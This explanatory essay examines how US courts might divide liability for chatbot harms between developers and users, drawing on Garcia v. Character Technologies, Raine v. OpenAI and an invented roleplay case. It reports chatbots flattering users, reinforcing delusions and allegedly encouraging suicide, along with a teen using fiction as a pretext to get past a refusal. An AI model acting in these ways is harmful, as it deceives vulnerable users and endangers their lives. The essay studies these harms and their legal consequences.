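# Dividing responsibility for AI harms between developers and users: roleplay, misuse, shared fault and warnings

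## Roleplay with AI models and the law of negligence and products

In roleplay, an AI model writes as a character, such as a detective or a lover. Most of these conversations presumably harm nobody, but some people have been injured or died after long exchanges with a chatbot, and they or their families have sued the companies behind it. Courts then have to decide how much of the loss should fall on the company that built the model and how much on the person who used it. They could make the company pay because it designed a model that continued the roleplay, leave the loss with the user who started the fiction and acted on it, or have a jury divide the loss by percentage of fault.

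Most of the lawsuits, and most of the law discussed below, are American. Hardly any of the lawsuits have gone to trial, so published accounts of the facts mostly repeat allegations.

In this section, the developer is the company that trains an AI model and sets its default behaviour. The deployer is the company that offers the model to the public in a product. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a small firm that pays to use OpenAI's model in a homework app is only a deployer. The user is the person who converses with the model. A general-purpose model is not sold for any particular task and can tutor, write code, give advice or play a character.

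### How a chatbot comes to play a character

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of which is people talking, so a model that predicts well can continue the speech of almost any character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, treat the polite helper users normally meet as one more character, the "AI Assistant", which later training teaches the model to play by default. They prompted three openly available models to play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. In that activity, the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the Assistant. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near that default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature pulled them away. In one test with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.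 The researchers could reduce the drift by holding the model's internal activity within a normal range. The models they tested were smaller than today's leading products, so the size of the effect in those products is uncertain.

A user can set the model's character by proposing a story, and a deployer can set it by writing a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user usually does not see. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of an instruction to play a maths tutor for a ninth-grade student. Who wrote the framing matters when deciding who created the risk.

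Memory lets a character persist across conversations. Many products carry notes about the user from one session to the next. This helps with ordinary tasks, but *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) warns that it can also support a delusion across conversations and deepen dependency. Some users carry the character over manually. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) describe a participant who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one new conversation after another.

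In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI conceded that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, a model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and had newer models answer the same messages. When the researchers included 350 earlier messages from the conversation, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user had voiced suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

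Warning signs that arrive one at a time are also easier to miss. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and added five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or scattered throughout. Mental health support workers defined the response they would expect. GPT-5.5 met that standard in 59% of conversations when the hints came together and in 3% when they were scattered. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%, so the weakness varies considerably between developers.

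OpenAI has reported progress on this problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* relayed the company's figure of over 95 percent reliability in longer conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced a 50% improvement in safe responses in OpenAI's long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and described short safety notes that carry over from one chat to the next. Peart and colleagues ran their tests in the two months after that announcement and still got the 3%. Both results can be right, because OpenAI tested acute danger, whereas the scattered hints in Peart and colleagues' tests stopped short of a crisis. The researchers also reached the models without the extra layers, such as memory and safety filters, that a finished product adds. The date matters in a lawsuit too, because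 evidence about one version of a model is a poor guide to another. When Moore and colleagues replayed their histories, GPT-4o showed delusion-linked behaviour at a rate of 50.3% and the later GPT-5.4 at 15.6%.

### Three patterns of roleplay

In open fiction, the user knows throughout that a machine is writing a part, but has less help keeping that in mind than a reader of novels does. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) points out that chatbots still lack the settled conventions that mark off books, films and games from reality. The same study borrows the word "bleed" from live roleplaying for emotions that pass from the game into the player's life, which can happen even to someone who believes nothing false. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a rule aimed at this boundary, quoted by thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The model must never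 deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another persona. Applying the rule depends on judging whether the user is sincere, since a character in a story can ask the same question as part of the story.

In believed fiction, the user starts with a story and comes to take it for fact. One participant in the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues began by using a chatbot to generate fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found several conversations that seemed to follow this course, and tried to work out which party drives it. They labelled some 390,000 messages from 19 people according to whether each endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that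 fades over time. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded within a turn or so. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest cumulative effect was the chatbot's on itself. Its earlier delusional messages raised the log-odds of another by 1.09 on average, roughly tripling the odds. All 19 people had volunteered their logs to research on chatbot harm, and the method shows that some messages regularly precede others, not that they cause them. Still, the finding counts against any account in which the user alone supplies the delusion and the chatbot merely echoes it.

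A user does not have to be foolish to be misled by a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that an agreeable chatbot can lead a user into false belief even if the user updates perfectly on the evidence. The chatbot can do this using only true statements, by choosing ones that confirm what the user already suspects.

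In pretext fiction, the user wants help that the model would otherwise refuse, so they present the request as part of a story or as research. The case for user responsibility looks strongest in this pattern because the user knows what is real. However, a person in a crisis may also use a pretext, and it is then weak evidence of how freely that person was choosing.

A single conversation can move from one pattern to another, and the transcript may not show when. Moore and colleagues revised their automatic labelling many times before it could tell roleplay from sincere statements, and it still made mistakes. In the study by Mehta and colleagues, human raters agreed only moderately on which user messages endorsed a delusion (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A jury would read the same kind of text, usually with an injured person or a grieving family present.

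Many of the best-known lawsuits do not involve roleplay in this strict sense. The psychiatrist Joe Pierre, interviewed in Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), counted at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, involving six adults and four minors, seven of whom had died by suicide. The complaints allege that chatbots encouraged suicide, drove users into psychosis or led them to kill. Much of this litigation concerns advice and companionship, where users speak as themselves and the chatbot answers as a confidant. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a 14-year-old conversed with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, is closer to roleplay in the strict sense. The same legal rules apply in both situations, but in roleplay the user has helped to create the fiction.

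### An invented case

The following case is invented, and later sections will return to it.

Owen is 41, works as an accountant and has no history of mental illness. He uses a general-purpose chatbot whose developer also runs the app. One evening he proposes a spy story in which he is a new recruit and the model is his handler. The model agrees and remarks that this will be fun to write. The app's memory carries the plot from session to session. By the third week Owen is writing about himself instead of a character. He reports that he is sleeping badly and that the same car keeps parking outside his house, and he asks whether the mission is real. Still in character as the handler, the model answers that it is real. In the fifth week he climbs onto a warehouse roof at night to collect documents that the story has placed there, falls, and breaks his hip. Nobody else is hurt. His medical bills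 and lost wages come to $100,000.

When he signed up, Owen accepted terms of use that he did not read. Throughout the chat, a line beneath the window said that the chatbot can make mistakes. No company employee saw the conversation.

### Who can bear the loss

Owen bears the $100,000 loss unless a court shifts it to the developer or, where a different company runs the app, to the deployer. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that a person harmed by a product can claim against anyone in the supply chain. People around the user may also be involved. A wife who saw what was happening might face the argument that she should have stepped in, and she may also bear part of the loss herself, as carer or, after a death, as the person who sues. A stranger could be hurt too. If Owen had landed on a night watchman, the watchman would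 have been injured despite having no part in the roleplay. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, list a similar set of parties whose instructions and interests the model should weigh: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, the users, and third parties.

The model itself is not on that list because it is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it owns nothing with which to pay. Nor can it be treated like an employee, whose employer must often pay for wrongs done on the job. Gabison and Xian explain that a true agency relationship requires both sides to agree, which a model cannot do. Many legal scholars conclude that AI failures belong under product liability, with the provider paying. Providers may object that they cannot predict what users will do with a general tool and so cannot price the risk. Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users could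 divide the risk by contract once courts or legislators have settled who bears it initially. That might work between Owen and the company, but the watchman has no contract with either of them.

### Negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must prove duty, breach, cause and damage, and the claim fails if any of the four is missing. Suppose a shopper slips on a puddle in a supermarket. The shop owes its customers reasonable care (duty). A worker saw the water and left it there for an hour (breach). The shopper would not have fallen on a dry floor, and a fall is the sort of accident that puddles cause (cause). She breaks her wrist (damage).

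Owen can plainly show damage, but duty, breach and causation are open. A court would have to decide whether the company owed a duty of care to an adult who asked for a spy story, and whether it was unreasonable to sell a model that would answer his question in character. Causation is probably the hardest element. Owen must show that the injury would not have happened without the company's conduct, and that the conduct was close enough to the injury for liability to be fair. On the second requirement, the company will argue that climbing onto a roof at night was a superseding cause, a later act so unforeseeable or independent that it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. It can also dispute the first requirement. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist interviewed by Psychiatric Times, expects companies to argue that obsessive use was a symptom of an illness that arose on its own. Owen's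 clean history would help him there, though it would not rule out a first episode.

### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a maker whose defective product caused injury has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant has to show a defect rather than a lack of care, and American law recognises three kinds of defect.

- A manufacturing defect is a fault in one copy. A single bicycle leaves the factory with a cracked fork while thousands of others are sound.
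- A design defect is a flaw in the plan, present in every copy. A heater tips over at a nudge and goes on glowing, when a cheap tilt switch would have turned it off.
- A warning defect is inadequate notice of a risk. A packet of sleeping tablets omits to mention that they can leave a driver drowsy the next morning.

The first would help Owen little, since he talked to the same model as everybody else. His natural claim is that the design was defective because the model stayed in the story when his messages suggested that he had left it. He could add that one line about mistakes did not warn of this particular danger.

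Gabison and Xian observe that when a strict liability claim concerns a product's design, courts may compare the product with available alternatives, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. In many states the claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer and feasible version that the maker could have used. These rules cover products, while harm caused by a service usually leads to a negligence claim. Software has features of both, so a chatbot company has good reason to call its chatbot a service.

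### What a motion to dismiss decides

Most court rulings so far decide only whether the law would give a remedy if the facts in the complaint were true. A defendant raises this question early in a case by filing a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California's state courts), which asks the judge to end the case before anyone hears evidence. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. If the law would give no remedy on those facts, the claim ends there, sometimes with leave to rewrite it. Otherwise, the parties exchange documents and testimony, perhaps argue a further motion on that evidence, and go to trial unless they settle.

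The *Garcia* ruling of May 2025 let several claims proceed, including one that treated the Character.AI app as a product. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, cautions that such a ruling does not establish that the alleged facts are true or that the claim will succeed. It is easy to read too much into the ruling. Psychiatric Times reports that the judge rejected the idea that chatbot output was speech at all, whereas Peart and colleagues report that she declined to rule that it was protected speech, which leaves the question open. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits, and a settlement sets no precedent.

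If Owen's complaint survived such a motion, he would have shown that the law offers a remedy if his allegations are true. He would still have to prove that the company's design was unreasonable or defective and that the design was the reason he was on the roof. The company could also ask the jury to assign him part of the fault.

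## The case for holding developers responsible

Owen proposed the spy story, but he did not decide how the model would play it. The company trained the model to stay in character, gave the app a memory, and chose when a safeguard should interrupt. Families suing over deaths they attribute to chatbots argue that a company that makes such choices should bear the loss when those choices prove dangerous. Several state attorneys general now make a related argument in their own suits.

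### What the developer controls

Two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, represent many of the plaintiffs. In November 2025 they filed the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) for four bereaved families and three surviving users of ChatGPT. The groups blame features that no user designed: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to flatter and agree, pressure to keep the conversation going, and constant availability. In The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, calls these "deliberate design decisions" that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The plaintiffs do not have to prove that the decisions were deliberate to win on strict liability, and intent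 would matter mainly if they asked for punitive damages.

The developer also receives every message. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes a complaint in which Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI could "identify and stop dangerous conversations" and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. Receiving a message is different from knowing what it means, and perhaps no employee ever read these, but the families argue that the company could have had software read them. A shop is in a similar position if it has a camera pointed at a puddle on its floor and nobody watches the screen. Dangerous conversations are presumably harder to detect than copyrighted text, and roleplay adds to the difficulty, since even researchers with time to refine their methods struggled to separate a user's fiction from sincere belief.

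The strongest part of the argument is that a developer can change the model for everybody at once. A careful user protects only one person, and a user who has begun to believe the story is badly placed to do even that. When Moore and colleagues replayed chat histories, the newer model showed far less delusion-linked behaviour even though the users' messages stayed the same. This comparison shows that a large part of the risk depended on something only the developer could alter, though it cannot identify which design choice made the difference or how real users would have answered the newer model.

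Judges have made much the same argument about physical goods. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that responsibility should fall wherever it would best reduce the danger, usually on the manufacturer. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the design of technology, has applied this reasoning to AI and proposed that legislators treat AI systems as products.

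### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The arguments got their first serious hearing in the case Megan Garcia brought over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The following are Garcia's allegations, as Judge Anne Conway recounted them in the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida.

Character.AI users can talto ready-made characters or make their own by entering a name and description. They can also write a persona for themselves. According to Garcia, even a custom character depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. How much a user's persona shaped the replies was uncertain.

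Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and app stores rated it suitable for 12-year-olds. He talked to characters presented as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly to two queens from *Game of Thrones*, Daenerys and Rhaenyra Targaryen, using the personas Daenero and Jaeden. Some of the exchanges were sexual. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it five days later and told the Daenerys character that he could come home to her right now. The character urged him to, and moments later he took his own life.

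Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the two had worked before. By her account, Google had refused in 2021 to release the founders' earlier model, LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had worried that people would "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The founders left and launched Character.AI about a year later. This suggests that people close to the technology had seen the danger before the public had the product. Garcia brought claims of product liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

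The defendants replied that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. Judge Conway began with a rule in their favour, that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. Courts had rejected claims that a video game or *Dungeons & Dragons* books led someone to harm. But a Florida trial court had allowed a product claim against the ride-hailing company Lyft by a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver. The plaintiff argued that the app had distracted the driver, so the fault lay in how the app worked, not in any idea it contained.

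Garcia complained about the app's content, namely the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, and about its design. She alleged that the app failed to check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent material, and had its characters imitate human habits such as stammering and pausing to type. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

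Florida law does not normally oblige anyone to prevent another person's suicide, which was an obstacle to Garcia's negligence claim. A hospital that takes a patient into custody has such a duty, but Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell. Judge Conway instead relied on a broader rule from *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), under which anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must reduce it or take precautions if they can control it. She held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. Owen could use this reasoning, since the risk starts with the product's release, regardless of who opened the story. A court outside Florida might define duty more narrowly, though.

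She also kept Google in the case, as the alleged maker of a component and as an alleged helper, and let the claims over deceptive practices and missing warnings proceed. She left the free-speech defence open and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim requires outrageous conduct, which in Florida typically means offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's exchanges took place through his phone and other devices. The company had also directed its conduct at Sewell, not his mother, who was not present to witness it.

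Judge Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over the two founders, and told the founders they could raise the question again after 90 days. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, overstated the ruling by presenting it as a finding that the court had jurisdiction over the founders because of their personal part in the product.

Character Technologies asked for permission to file an immediate appeal, but the judge refused, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others on terms they did not publish. No court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

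### Can a court separate the app from its words?

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between defects in the app and ideas in the app "illusory". He argues that nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does, and this one produces words. He also regards an app's design as part of its maker's expression, which the First Amendment should protect like any other expression. In his view, intangible things should never count as products.

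The best reply to Goldman's objection is to ask whether the company could fix the alleged defect without deciding what a character may say. Age checks and buttons for reporting problems work the same way whatever the character says, so they do seem separable from its speech. The separation is much less clear for flattery or human mannerisms, which consist of the words themselves. Goldman's objection is therefore strongest for the features that matter most in roleplay.

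Owen's claim shows how hard it is to separate what a model says from how the app is designed. He could complain that the model told him the mission was real, or that the app had no means of stepping out of the story when a sleepless user asked whether it was true. A competent lawyer would plead the missing safeguard, and Goldman could fairly answer that both complaints describe the same exchange. Still, that safeguard would leave the company and its users free to invent any plot they liked, which is a good reason for a court to treat it as design.

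Goldman adds that some fixes may be unconstitutional. He wrote that the First Amendment bars government from requiring age checks online, "until we hear otherwise", so an app could not be defective for lacking one. About five weeks after the *Garcia* order, the Supreme Court weakened this point in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, upholding a Texas law that requires websites with a large share of sexual material to verify visitors' ages. The First Amendment therefore no longer bars all age-check requirements, but whether government can impose them on general chatbots, which are a different kind of service, remains unsettled.

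Goldman's last worry is that if Google can be liable as a component maker, any developer that licenses a model might have to pay for whatever a deployer builds with it, and developers might stop licensing. The order is narrower. Judge Conway said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. The claim survived because of the allegation that Google contributed its own technology and took a substantial part in building it into the app. Goldman makes a stronger point when he says that evidence could change the outcome. It might show, for instance, that Google or Character Technologies dealt with the concerns of 2021 before the app came out.

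### The coordinated cases in California

With *Garcia* settled, the main test of developer responsibility has moved to San Francisco. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve suits against OpenAI from several California counties into one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared pretrial work, such as document requests, expert witnesses and common questions of law, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* calls the step a significant procedural development, which is fair, though the step is only procedural. OpenAI supported the petition for coordination, while the Raine family and a bank that had brought another of the suits opposed it.

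The petition covered eight of the twelve suits. Five of the eight concern deaths, including those of Adam Raine, aged 16, and Amaurie Lacey, aged 17. Three adults who survived, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, say that ChatGPT caused them to have delusions. All eight suits concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, so the court does not have to compare many versions of the model.

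The core claims are strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with unfair business practices and, for the families, wrongful death. Four of the families also rely on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, arguing that a breach of it is itself proof of negligence. This argument is ambitious because the statute was written with human helpers in mind, and somebody at the company would presumably have to have acted deliberately. The product claims are more conventional. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. In California a plaintiff can prove a design defect on that basis without first describing a safer alternative, although a judge may decide that a technology is too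 complicated to judge by ordinary expectations.

The proceeding has grown quickly. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted four new private suits in San Francisco on 14 October alone, and Tech Justice Law expected them to join the proceeding. Gibson (2026), in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, reports that the allegations in the group's new filings include invasion of privacy and manslaughter.

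One case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family allege that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it raised existential ideas he had not asked about. They say it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he voiced suicidal thoughts. If they can prove that the model introduced the role, much of the usual argument for blaming the user would no longer apply. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports his father as saying that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The full transcripts should show who used them first, which the count alone does not. Mathias died months after OpenAI had publicly promised better safeguards for people in crisis, so the company could not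 blame the danger on its 2025 model alone.

The San Francisco Focal reported that by 1 December 2026 the proceeding held 33 suits and was now before Judge Ethan Schulman. The February order had frozen all challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge was in place. OpenAI has since argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service. The Focal's report still describes whether it is a product or a service as a central question, so Judge Schulman does not appear to have decided it on a demurrer. The answer matters a great deal to both sides, because if ChatGPT is a product, it is subject to a body of law that George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) says some would call "highly punitive".

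A federal court may reach some of these questions first. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because the California proceeding would not resolve all of the suit's claims.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general make many of the same factual accusations but mostly use a different kind of law. Kentucky sued first, in a case against Character Technologies that rests on consumer-protection, privacy and related laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June 2026, Florida filed the first state suit against OpenAI, also naming its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Week's *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids* quotes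 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, as saying that OpenAI and Altman had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of our kids".

Florida's 83-page complaint accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting how safe and reliable its products are and of gathering children's data without adequate parental oversight, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI claiming its downplaying safety issues* (2026). OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* reports that the state is suing under its deceptive-practices act and for public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that harms the community at large. The state seeks damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and orders to change how the company operates.

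On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit against OpenAI. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and the secondary charge is that it collected children's data without proper consent. The attorneys general also cite flattery and imitated emotion as signs that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. They describe suicides, violence and delusions mainly to show that the company's assurances were false.

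In an injury case, a family must link a particular design to a particular death. A state alleging deception must instead show that the company misled consumers, which it can often do using public statements and internal documents. What one user typed or believed has little bearing on that, so shared fault mostly stops being an issue. But a state victory would establish only that OpenAI should not have described ChatGPT as safe. It would not settle who pays when somebody like Owen gets hurt, and a company could avoid much of the legal risk by promising less. The civil penalties would also go to the state, not the families. Florida's nuisance claim is closer to injury law because it concerns the harm itself.

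The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, welcomed the Florida suit. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* says that "No law has an AI exemption". That is persuasive for consumer law, which covers almost anything a business sells. It is harder to apply to product liability, because courts still disagree about whether product liability covers software.

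### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred any defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A chatbot company facing a claim like Owen's in California could not defend itself by saying that the model wrote the fatal sentence by itself and that nobody at the company chose it. The families rely on the same idea as the law, that a company is responsible for what its system does even when no person chose the words.

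AB 316 does less than that idea might suggest, because it leaves every other defence in place, including arguments about causation and foreseeability and evidence that someone else was at fault. The company could still point to Owen's decision to climb onto the roof. The law also applies to people who "used" the AI. If Owen had landed on the night watchman and the watchman had sued him, Owen could not have defended himself by saying that the chatbot did it.

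The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would go considerably further. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises about the product, or defects that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The definition would settle whether AI systems are products or services, a question that Judge Conway considered and the court in San Francisco is now considering. Deployers would be liable mainly where they had substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it, so developers would bear the primary responsibility. The bill would also stop companies from unreasonably using contract terms to escape liability, which would help users who, like Owen, had accepted terms they never read.

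The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

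## The case for holding users responsible

The AI LEAD Act would place most of the loss on developers. The argument for leaving it with users begins with how much they contribute to a roleplay. Owen proposed the spy story, cast himself as the recruit and returned to it for five weeks. He could have closed the app on any evening. The company sent him only words, and adults are free to read what they like, including reckless investment tips. If they act on what they read, the law usually treats the decision as their own.

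Owen also knew things the company could not easily find out, such as how he was coping at work and whether he meant to go near the warehouse. A novelist trying out a plot and a man losing his grip on reality can type the same sentence. If a developer had to pay whenever it guessed wrong, it would have reason to interrupt or refuse dark stories for everyone, and most of those affected would have been in no danger.

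This argument applies better to fiction used as a pretext than to fiction the user believes. Owen tried to check the story by asking whether the mission was real, and the false answer made it harder for him to decide to stop. The argument also assumes the user is an adult, but the case that tests it most fully involves a 16-year-old boy.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC, later expanded the allegations in the *First Amended Complaint*, the source for the family's account here.

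By late autumn Adam was writing to the chatbot about anxiety and numbness, and in December he mentioned suicide. The family allege that over the next months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, sometimes alongside crisis resources, and kept the conversation going after he reported several attempts. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to find a sign of his plan and stop him, it urged him to keep the sign hidden. It also offered to help him write a note to his parents.

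When ChatGPT at first resisted one of his questions, Adam used fiction as a pretext, saying that the question was for a character, and the chatbot answered. Taken alone, this exchange is good evidence for OpenAI. But the family say that ChatGPT had brought up creative writing first, in a message that also allowed for the possibility that he was asking for personal reasons. They add that OpenAI instructed the model in its rules to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they really meant. If that is right, Adam's pretext worked partly because of OpenAI's own instructions.

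According to the complaint, OpenAI gradually loosened those rules. Until May 2024, its models had to refuse to engage with self-harm. Days before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, the company instead told it to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care". Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The family attribute the rise to the rule changes, although his worsening condition could also explain it.

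Edelson PC also answer the point that only the user knows what the user means. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. But the same software gave the last image he sent, hours before his death, a self-harm risk of 0%. That helps the family show that the safeguards were poor, but makes it harder to argue that the company understood what was happening that night. Their count of mentions of suicide, 1,275 by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, is weaker evidence than it seems, because chatbots write long replies and a message urging him to call a suicide hotline would presumably add to ChatGPT's total.

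On 25 November 2025, OpenAI filed its answer, the document in which a defendant responds to the allegations and lists its defences. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a statement from the same day, the company promised to start with the facts and make its case respectfully. It gave the court the chat transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check how either side chose its quotations.

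OpenAI mainly disputes causation. In its filing, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to the trade publication Carrier Management, OpenAI said he had told the chatbot that his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

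The company then turned to Adam's conduct, pleading "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, which relies on NBC News. The wording seems meant to keep every version of the defence available. OpenAI named three rules it said he had broken: users under 18 need a parent's permission, nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and nobody may bypass its safety measures. It also relied on a clause limiting its liability, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit* reports, and on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

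Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". This is a good reply to the charge that he bypassed the safeguards, particularly if the chatbot was the first to mention fiction, but a weaker one to the argument about his history. The complaint quotes Adam as telling the chatbot that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and a jury would have to consider whether he would have died anyway. Under California law, however, the company's conduct need only have been a substantial factor, not the only cause, and a defendant cannot escape liability merely because the person it harmed was already fragile.

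The referrals could help either side. More than 100 of them show that a safeguard existed and often worked as OpenAI intended. They also show that the software repeatedly detected the danger, but the family says the conversation continued afterward. Much will depend on what the chatbot wrote immediately after each referral.

As far as published reports show, no court has tried the case or ruled on any of these defences. The case is now part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Schulman was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs. The lawyers whose petition led to the Superior Court of California order had expected the defendants to raise the same defences in all eight of their cases, so an early ruling on any of these defences could affect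 many families.

### Games, films and a mushroom guide

In similar disputes over games, films and books, American courts have mostly ruled for the companies that sold them. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), Sheila Watters sued the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons* after her teenage son, a devoted player, killed himself. She argued that the publisher should have kept the game from mentally fragile people, or at least warned that players might lose control of their minds. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Kentucky law, ruled against her. The judges reasoned that the publisher could not check every buyer's mental health and could hardly have foreseen a suicide that the boy's own mother had not. They treated the suicide as a superseding cause and declined to extend strict liability to words and pictures.

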